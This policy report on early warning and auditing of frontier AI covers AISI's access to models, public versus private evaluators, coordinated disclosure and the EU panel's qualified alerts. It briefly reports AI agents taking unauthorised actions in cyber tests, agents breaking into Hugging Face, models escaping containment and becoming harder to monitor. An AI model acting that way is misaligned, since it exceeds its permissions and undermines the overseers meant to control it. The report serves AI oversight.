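The Cabinet Office mentioned GPT-6 Astra because journalists had asked about another model. Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although similar American organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. The company hadn't explained why. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the US government had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, but AISI could still test it.

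Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. If so, the goodwill AISI had spent almost three years earning from developers wasn't enough to protect its access. British officials had already worried about a protectionist shift among American technology companies.

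The usual proposal for getting companies to cooperate is a legal duty. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, arguing after AISI's November letter that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This would help if a company preferred not to cooperate. It would do little against an American export order, and might leave British customers without the model as well.

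An agreement between the British and American governments looks more promising. AISI and CAISI have already done joint tests, so CAISI could test a model first and share the results with AISI under agreed secrecy rules. Britain would get a warning but wouldn't get to run its own tests. Britain should also decide what AISI will do if it doesn't receive a model before release, such as setting aside staff to test it on release day.

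### Losing people and independence

Public bodies struggle to keep the few people who can do this work. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year outside its senior leadership, while some of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. They accept the lower pay for a while, and several call their time there a "tour of duty". An institute that expects people to leave after two years can prepare by writing down its methods and having two people learn each test.

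Reorganisations cause losses that are harder to plan for. When Burnham abolished AISI's parent department, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* But the move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister, which may have helped its November letter reach him. In the United States, CISA, which helps lead the NSA's benchmark, lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June. In Brussels, Benifei considers the AI Office's staff nowhere near sufficient for the risks.

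Political pressure can be indirect. The EU official who discussed access to Mythos also said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. Britain has a smaller version of this problem. The October package that gave AISI £120 million also included a new biosecurity laboratory, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies AISI tests. The credits don't go to AISI, but a minister who wants them to continue has a reason to dislike an embarrassing test result.

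AISI's leaders have mixed roles too. Jade Leung became its vice-chair in September while also serving as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is meant to promote growth from AI as well as set strategy (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her dual role gives AISI a direct route to decision-makers, which scores 2 on the scale for that tie, but it could make it awkward for AISI to criticise a policy she helped to shape. Personal financial conflicts are easier to resolve. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI, although keeping it would have made him far richer.

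The usual protection against such pressure is scrutiny by people outside government, and secrecy makes that difficult. In September a committee of MPs investigating AI and work complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members would be away. The committee didn't suggest that AISI was hiding anything, and a small institute may just have been busy. But legislators who can't get a meeting have little chance of finding out whether officials withheld a warning. A few members with security clearance could review the secret findings, and the dates officials received them, twice a year.

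Testing institutes can also cause the incidents they are meant to warn about. In 2026 AISI publicly reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. It found no real-world harm. A government that gives an institute models with their safeguards removed should hold the institute to the containment rules it would want a company to follow, and have someone outside the institute check compliance.

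## Dividing the work between public and private bodies

Government institutes and private evaluators now test many of the same models for the same dangers. Some overlap is useful, but few people can do this work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Governments and funders therefore have to decide which tasks need a public body and which are worth duplicating.

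### What nine other industries do

Older industries divide auditing between public and private bodies in different ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. It splits an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. It rates each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors. Four of these make up what it calls criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to check a company's claims. The other three are market concentration, rarity of skills and public attention.

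| What the audit covers | Average rating | Steps that involve a public body | Public audit staff per $25 billion of industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | All three | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | All three | 600–900 |
| Medical software and devices | 2.3 | All three | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | All three | No comparable figure |
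| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two | No comparable figure |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | One | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | One | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | One | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | One | Under 30 |

Governments do more of the work themselves where the ratings are higher. From this pattern Stein and colleagues derive a three-step logic:

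1. *Criticality.* If the audit is critical, a public body should do it, or a specialist whom the public body appoints.
2. *Efficiency.* If it isn't, ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them cheaply. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. *Suitability.* Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need full (white-box) or partial (grey-box) access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could run black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and audit how companies govern themselves and protect their systems. The government would accredit these firms and set their standards.

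The study shows how governments divide the work, but not whether the division makes anyone safer. Its ratings also rely on rough proxies, such as using the number of Google News results to measure public attention. It rates AI between 1.7 and 2.9, a range that extends from below the rating for power grids to above the rating for nuclear plants. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are modest could therefore use the same logic to argue for leaving nearly everything to private firms.

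The division of work between public and private bodies changes over time. In several industries, including aviation and medicine, officials first learned by examining companies closely, then wrote standard tests that private auditors could take over. Testing for a new danger from AI could likewise start in a public institute and move to private auditors once it becomes routine.

### How many people it takes

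Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. For each regulator they studied, they divided the number of audit staff by the industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024. The method is crude, as they acknowledge. The nuclear estimate is based on about 40 people and a market of well under $1 billion, so a small error in the size of that market changes the result by hundreds of staff.

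That calculation is now out of date because AI revenue has grown. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, which implies about 200 staff at the medical ratio and 880 at the aviation ratio. AISI had roughly 100 staff in May 2026 and the EU AI Office about 125 in October, both below the lower figure.

Revenue is a poor guide to the amount of work, though, because a company can double its sales without releasing more models. The study's other estimate, from 11 specialists, is more useful to a monitor. If the risks are high, the specialists would want 10 to 100 experts to spend a month attacking each model, and as many again to spend a month testing what it can do with extra tools. If six developers each released four important models a year, these two tests would take 480 to 4,800 person-months, or 40 to 400 full-time staff.

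Evaluators rarely get a month to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Work that would take one person ten months, or about 210 working days, would take more than 50 people to finish in four days, even if they could divide it perfectly. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Hiring more people can't solve this by itself, so both public and private bodies need to build and automate their tests before the model arrives.

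### Who should write the tests

One body can write a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford, describes four arrangements for writing tests: a government institute writes the test, the institute and contractors write it together, outsiders receive funding to write it independently, or the AI company writes it. The memo adapts the framework from Stein's earlier study and shares three authors with it, so the agreement between the two is not independent support.

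The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among these, but its detailed discussion numbers only eight. The table applies them to one of the memo's examples, a black-box test of whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The entries for urgency, cost and ease of checking do not come from the memo.

| Criterion | Black-box cyber test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Medium; experts work both inside and outside government |
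| Secret information | Mostly unnecessary |
| Urgency | High, since models already find and exploit software flaws |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weaker for developers, because others suffer much of it |
| Access to the model | Ordinary customer access is enough |
| Cost | Moderate; experts' time and computing power |
| Skill in the testing method | Medium |
| Ease of checking the test | Good, if a second team can rerun it |

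Thurnherr and colleagues first exclude anyone who lacks the skills, money or access to do the work. They then ask who would be fastest, who is independent enough, and whether officials could detect a bad test. For cyber tests, they suggest funding several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring companies to produce tests that others can verify. They would keep a test for detailed bioweapon instructions inside government because it needs classified knowledge and deep access to the model.

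The US government has done nearly the opposite on cyber by giving the NSA a leading role in a classified benchmark. That makes sense for judging attacks on sensitive government systems. But if most of the necessary knowledge is public, relying only on the classified benchmark gives up the speed and outside checking that several funded groups could provide.

If a developer plans to release a model's weights, the people writing the test also need to be able to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as any user could once the weights are public. Thurnherr and colleagues add that weights can leak, which is a reason to test some closed models in the same way.

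### When the aim is warning

A monitor's evidence only has to be good enough to justify preparation, whereas an auditor's findings have to survive a company's objections, perhaps in court. An estimated 60% chance that a model can break into a hospital network would be a weak basis for a fine but a good reason to call the hospitals. A company can also follow its safety policy fully while its model gains a dangerous ability, in which case an auditor would correctly report full compliance and nobody would be warned about the ability.

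Speed therefore deserves more weight than either framework gives it. Thurnherr and colleagues say the quickest capable actor, or combination of actors, should build a test when serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists. Both conditions are normal in early warning. Speed also matters after the test, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. For example, a finding that a model can't run a cyberattack alone should lapse when the developer gives the model better tools.

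Duplication can make a warning much more reliable, even though it looks wasteful in an audit. In the earlier hypothetical, a second independent source raised the share of alarms that were correct from 30% to 77%. Two bodies achieve this only if they use different tests or data, so a funder shouldn't pay a second team to repeat the first team's tests.

Stein favours a public body partly because the work involves sensitive information, but such a body may classify its results along with its methods. It should decide in advance which conclusions it could release without revealing the test questions, such as that a model has passed a stated level of skill.

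### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Public body | Private body |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can use classified intelligence; mostly gets unreleased models by agreement | Whatever developers agree to, sometimes including staff and internal records |
| Pay | Limited by civil-service rules | Can be higher, if donors or clients provide the money |
| Conflicts of interest | National companies, investment, diplomacy | Fees, free computing, friendships, future jobs |
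| Secrecy | Classification and ministers' caution | Confidentiality agreements and redactions |
| Continuity | Can outlast a grant, but a new government can reorganise it | Depends on donors, clients and further invitations |
| Power to compel | Whatever the law grants | None of its own |

The best argument for public bodies is that developers can dictate terms to everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A public body could enforce a minimum of 20 working days, whereas SecureBio was offered four and could only accept or refuse. A public body can also test a model against secret knowledge of weapons, and it doesn't rely on the developer for business.

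One objection is that the main testing institutes don't have this power yet, and that a government may use it secretly. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework under which officials review new models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects that the process is confidential even though it gives the government priority access. Political favour can also affect whose evidence officials accept. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that administration officials had distrusted leading evaluators because of their ideological leanings, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

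Supporters of private bodies argue that government is too slow and that a single regulator would be stuck with one approach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that joined the scheme would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and the private bodies would compete on cost, methods and standards. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, which campaigns for a similar system.

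Brundage and colleagues also want private auditors, but would give them the deep access that Stein and colleagues mostly reserve for public bodies and their appointees. This access would include training processes, staff interviews and records of how a company divides its computing power. They describe four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches the first at best. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which isn't yet feasible. Several of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators that could gain business from the plan.

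In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies with the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans. If an analyst refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government had certified these agencies too, but any penalties came years later and never threatened their survival.

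Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but Scholl's example is a serious problem for any market in which developers choose their own auditors. The problem is much smaller for observatories, which compete for readers. If Epoch AI publishes a flattering estimate and a rival proves it wrong, Epoch AI loses credibility with the people who use its data. Competition is therefore more useful among observatories than among such auditors.

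Staff ties to AI companies can bias private bodies, as money can. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that assessors may still own shares in a former employer or hope to join a company they assess. Banning all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models. Publishing these ties and keeping affected staff out of the final judgement seems more realistic.

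### Promised and required audits

Private auditors are gaining a role under both voluntary promises and new laws. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, which include internal monitoring and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

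CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. The published terms don't specify what the auditors may see, whom they must tell about a danger, or whether they may publish.

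Voluntary promises may also not survive a change of government. In late 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, reporters asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety pledges they had made to President Biden. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, beginning on 1 January 2028. An auditor must check every year whether the developer is following the law's rules on safety frameworks, and must assess its internal controls. The state Senate's version of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may insist on review at its offices and restrict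 note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

These audits will probably give little early warning. At its current rate of growth, METR's time horizon will be about 12 times its present length when the requirement takes effect, and the first reports will come even later. State officials may not see the most useful parts of the reports. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted report. The simplest improvements would be to add that right and to require auditors to report urgent dangers as soon as they find them.

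Other governments are building systems for licensing or registering auditors. California enacted two laws in September 2026, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set up a national system of licensed verifiers. Fathom helped draft it, and OpenAI supports that part of the bill.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

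Under the Illinois Senate's text, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But those rules don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and hopes to keep that client for another five years. A critical report could cost the auditor $10 million in future fees, even if the client pays for that report in full.

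Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has a similar weakness. In September Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic pays for this work, and Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that the two companies didn't address the possible conflict of interest in their press releases. Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

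After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs jointly founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. The association insured the boilers it inspected, so it had a good financial reason to find faults. For AI, Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a separate body to audit the auditors.

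In a workable version, every large developer would pay a fee into a common fund. A public body would accredit evaluators and assign them to developers at random for a fixed term of two or three years. This would prevent developers from dismissing a critical evaluator and make it hard for ministers to choose one they favour. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a random draw might produce a poor match, so it should include only those with the right skills and no serious conflict of interest.

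### How to assign a task

A government or funder can assign a monitoring task in five steps:

1. Write down the question, who will act on the answer, and how soon they need it.
2. List what the tester must see. Classified knowledge or a model without safeguards points to a public body or its appointed specialists, while public data points to a private one.
3. Among the bodies that qualify, choose the one that can give a useful first answer soonest. If it has a conflict of interest, have someone else check the work.
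4. If a wrong answer would be costly, pay a second body to use a different test.
5. Agree who may publish what, and what happens if access fails.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether an unreleased model can guide someone through making an advanced biological weapon. The tester needs classified knowledge and a version of the model without safeguards, so a public institute should write and run the main test with cleared specialists. A non-profit such as SecureBio could separately test whether the model helps with ordinary, unclassified laboratory problems. The institute would give the ministry the results immediately and publish the model's skill level, but not the test questions. If the developer refused access, the institute would test the developer's newest released model and announce the refusal.

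An agency that protects small businesses might want to know how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones at breaking into networks. A private observatory can measure this using only released models, and the results contain few secrets, so it can publish an estimate every month while AISI makes its own with different tests. Their 2026 estimates were close enough for the agency to plan around a four-month lag. The observatory should publish its scores and how it calculates the lag, so that another group can continue the series if the observatory's funding ends.

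## Getting a warning to people who can act on it

People can fail to act on even an early, accurate warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin draw on reviews of past military and political surprises. In several of those cases, somebody had seen the danger coming.

### Why warned people don't act

Sometimes an adversary hides what it is doing, as Russia did when it made its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine look like training exercises. Sometimes analysts see the signs and explain them away. In 1968 American analysts noticed a communist build-up in Vietnam but didn't expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday, so its timing and size surprised them. Leaders may also be too busy with current events to think about an unlikely disaster, which is why they didn't keep paying attention to the many warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19. Organisations may each hold a piece of the evidence without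 passing it on. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers stopped American intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time.

Better access to companies would help against deception, but it would do little about failures like Tet, where the analysts already had the evidence. For such cases, Langan Riekhof and Lin want decision-makers to have a permanent devil's advocate who makes them plan for events they consider unlikely. A busy minister needs a short warning with a specific request. To get past the barriers between them, organisations need to agree on a route, with names and phone numbers, before they have a warning to send.

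The barriers between officials and AI researchers may be the easiest of these problems to fix. Langan Riekhof and Lin say DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington partly because officials seldom talked to AI researchers. They also blame a failure of imagination, because China watchers assumed that a country short of the best chips couldn't compensate with better software. A monthly call with a few researchers might have corrected both mistakes.

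Leaders can also ignore a warning that they received and understood, because it came too early, seemed improbable or didn't suit their plans. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that reviews after a disaster focus too much on failures to warn, which lets policymakers avoid blame for having no plan. They want reviews to examine why leaders didn't heed the warnings and the consequences of inaction. A monitor's record of its warnings should therefore show what each recipient did. Monitors also have an interest in blaming recipients, so the record should include warnings that turned out to be wrong.

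### Coordinated disclosure

Software security already has a routine for passing on dangerous knowledge. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. A June 2024 proposal, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, adapted this routine to AI as coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. It covers abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, attacking software or evading human control. Its recommendations are for the United States, and have three steps:

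1. *A finder reports the ability.* The finder may be the developer, an evaluator under contract, a government tester or an independent researcher. Ideally, Congress would oblige developers to report. Others could report voluntarily, and the law would protect whistleblowers.
2. *A coordinator sorts the report.* A small office, preferably in government, works out what kind of danger the report concerns and how urgent it is, then sends it to people who can respond.
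3. *Defenders check it and prepare.* Each kind of danger has a standing working group under an agency that knows the subject. A group on biological weapons might include the health department and the companies that make DNA to order, which could screen their customers' orders better.

The coordinator would cost about $8 million a year, employ 15 people and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year, or just over one a week. That workload seems to leave enough time to sort reports but not to verify them, so the agencies would need their own testers.

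To show how urgent a warning is, the proposal recommends copying a scheme that American officials use for software flaws, which sorts each flaw by what the reader should do, from monitoring it to acting immediately. This is more useful than a severity score, because a hospital manager wouldn't know how to respond to a score of 7.4.

In the proposal's example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the cyber-defence agency CISA. CISA confirms the result and takes it to the White House, while the developer makes the model harder to steal. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws and repair them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

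In 2024, it was safe to assume that defenders would have a year. The recent estimates that open-weight models catch up on cyber abilities in four to seven months would leave them roughly half that time or less. The scheme also depends on attackers either not knowing about the ability or having no model with it, and both conditions may fail on the same day if a company releases a model with weak safeguards.

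Several of the experts worried that a system built to report sudden jumps would miss an ability that grew a little at a time. Ten successive gains of 10%, none of them alarming, multiply an ability by about 2.6. Under the proposal, the working groups would therefore eventually track small improvements continuously, by running or requesting tests and collecting information more often and in more detail. The proposal left the start date open because experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve. There is little reason to wait, given that METR's time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

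By late 2026 the United States had some of these parts, but not the one in the middle.

| Part | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finders | Company test teams, METR and other private evaluators, AISI and CAISSI |
| Duty to report abilities | President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had imposed one. California receives confidential summaries about internal use, and a federal reporting bill has been before Congress since June |
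| Coordinator | No public sign of one for all dangers. The Treasury's clearinghouse handles software flaws |
| Defenders | Furthest along for cyber, where the June 2026 order gives infrastructure companies early access to models |
| Channels for insiders | California's reporting office and, for people who work with companies under EU supervision, the AI Office's whistleblower tool |

The gap matters most for dangers that no existing agency is responsible for. Without a coordinator, an evaluator who discovers that a model can run AI research on its own has no obvious office to report it to. Under the proposal, the coordinator would handle such dangers until it found someone better placed to take them over.

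### The EU's qualified alert

The EU has written a warning route into law. A Scientific Panel of outside experts can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal notice of risk. The law's own text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, gives the grounds and contents, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds the procedure:

1. *Grounds.* The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the law's conditions for systemic risk. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
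2. *Vote.* Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the whole panel has to approve it. With 60 members, that means 31.
3. *Contents.* The alert gives a contact at the company, the facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant.
4. *Decision.* The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The clock starts when the alert is complete, and if the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives.
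5. *Powers.* Before acting, the Office informs the AI Board, where national governments sit. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the company. The Commission may also classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties on safety, security and incident reporting. If the Office decides against all this, it closes the alert.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits early warning, but "concrete" is harder to satisfy. A model that can hack into European hospitals clearly qualifies, but one that speeds up AI research might not. The second ground adds little for frontier models that the Commission already treats as systemic risks.

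The AI Office can use its powers without an alert. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and some of them concerned safety and outside testing. An alert mainly adds a deadline, and a weak one, because the rules don't require the Office to explain why it closed an alert.

Asking for evidence requires the agreement of only a third of the members, or 20 people. The member leading one of the panel's tasks can then ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from a company. The request must show that the work can't proceed without the documents and that it asks for no more than necessary. The Office again has two weeks, but here it must give reasons if it refuses.

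Only the member leading the task and the contributors to it, normally two, may see the documents. If these three find proof that a model is dangerous, they need 28 more votes from colleagues who haven't seen the proof to issue an alert, and they have signed a promise not to reveal confidential information. The regulation doesn't specify how much they may tell the rest of the panel. The panel should settle this in its rules of procedure before it has a real case, perhaps by agreeing on a summary format that leaves out trade secrets.

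The delays also add up. If the Office takes two weeks to approve the request, the company four weeks to answer, the panel one week to vote and the Office two more weeks to decide, nine weeks pass before the EU acts on the model. METR's time horizon grows by about half in that time. When the panel already has enough public evidence, it should vote without requesting documents.

### The panel's first six months

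The Commission appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and none may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

National quotas for the panel had caused a dispute before anyone joined. The rules call for one to three experts from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments had pressed the Commission into adopting these quotas.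 He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone who understood the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use its exceptions and pick independent evaluators and younger researchers.

The Commission mostly kept to the quotas. The European Commission's list of members shows that the panel has someone from each of the 27 EU countries, and that people from outside the EU hold 11 of the 12 places open to other nationalities. Those 11 include Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Miles Brundage from the United States. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI testing company Apollo Research, is one of three Germans. The quotas therefore left room for leading specialists, and they may make national governments more willing to trust an alert.

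Members who abstain could make an alert harder to issue, because it needs a majority of all 60 members, not just of those who vote. If 20 abstain because they can't judge a claim about, say, automated AI research, 31 of the remaining 40 have to support the alert, or more than three-quarters.

The panel faced an early test in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel already existed, but the AI Office couldn't use its powers until 2 August. A European association of small technology companies complained that Europe had met the breach with "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

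On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The meeting covered models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

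These are good questions, but they came more than two months after the breach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models still in testing also matters here. If the law doesn't cover them, an alert about an unreleased model might give the AI Office nothing to enforce.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a qualified alert. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November covers its questions to companies and its plans for future work, but mentions no alert. The panel could still have sent one confidentially, because the list of documents that its secretariat must publish doesn't mention alerts by name. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing the number of alerts each year and the dates it received and closed them.

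### Telling everyone or telling a few

A qualified alert goes to one office, but the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, public on 21 September 2026. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. World leaders were gathering in New York that week, so it was a very good time to attract attention.

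The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. That is honest, but a minister can't tell from it whether to prepare for next spring or for 2035. The brief also wouldn't be a fully independent second source for an EU alert, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one.

Public and confidential warnings have different costs. The comparison here rests on reasoning about incentives, not on measured effects.

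| | Confidential warning | Public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | A few can start repairs quietly, while everyone else stays exposed | Everyone can prepare, including people the monitor has never heard of |
| Attackers | They learn nothing unless somebody leaks | They learn that the ability exists, and perhaps where to look |
| Markets | No panic, but recipients could trade on what they know | Prices may overreact, though all investors learn at the same time |
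| The monitor, after a false alarm | Only the recipients lose confidence, but nobody else can check its record | Critics can quote the mistake for years, but outsiders can set it against past successes |

The number of people who have to act is a good guide to whether a warning should be private or public. If one company can repair the flaw, the warning can go to that company alone, but if thousands of hospitals have to update their systems, it won't stay secret. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the warning. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) with 100. At that point attackers will probably hear about the flaw anyway, so there is little reason to keep the warning from the remaining defenders.

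Many warnings should start confidentially and become public on a fixed date. Software researchers often wait 90 days before publishing, which may be too long for AI. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous cyber ability on 1 January and a monitor finds out on 1 February. If open-weight models are four months behind, anyone could have the same ability from 1 May. With a 90-day delay, the public would hear on 2 May, a day after that. With a 60-day delay, they would hear on 2 April and have about four weeks to prepare.

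About 400 scientists proposed a similar sequence for incidents in October 2026. In an open letter described in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they asked for an international registry of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. According to the same article, Virkkunen had told Reuters the previous Friday, the day of the panel's special meeting, that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

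False alarms do less damage if the monitor has said how likely it was to be wrong. As the earlier calculation showed, a decent method's warnings may be right only three times in ten when real changes are rare. A monitor that calls the change "imminent" each time will then be wrong seven times in ten, but one that gives it a 30% chance each time will have stated the odds accurately. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because defenders acted and nothing happened. The monitor should therefore predict what AI will be able to do, which people can check whether or not the defence works.

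### A model warning notice

A useful notice fits on one page. In this invented example, a monitor writes to a health ministry on 8 December 2026 about a closed model called Model K.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 1 July 2027, anyone will be able to download a model that matches Model K at breaking into hospital networks in tests. |
| Probability | 75% |
| Evidence | Model K broke into 8 of 10 test networks on 1 December 2026. Two groups using different tests estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Neither group has tested hospital systems. |
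| Expected date | Between 1 April and 1 July 2027 |
| Suggested action | By 1 March, hospitals update their remote-access software and close unused accounts. The ministry checks 50 hospitals in the following two weeks. |
| Expiry date | 1 July 2027, or sooner if new measurements put the lag outside four to seven months |

The notice states the main weakness in its evidence, so the ministry doesn't have to learn of it from a critic. The action has its own deadline, a month before the earliest expected date. When the notice expires, the monitor announces whether the claim came true and either withdraws the warning or issues a new one with fresh evidence. Without an expiry date, officials can't tell which old warnings still apply.

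The probability lets the ministry compare costs. Suppose the updates cost €2 million and would prevent €20 million of damage if the claim comes true. Acting is worthwhile when

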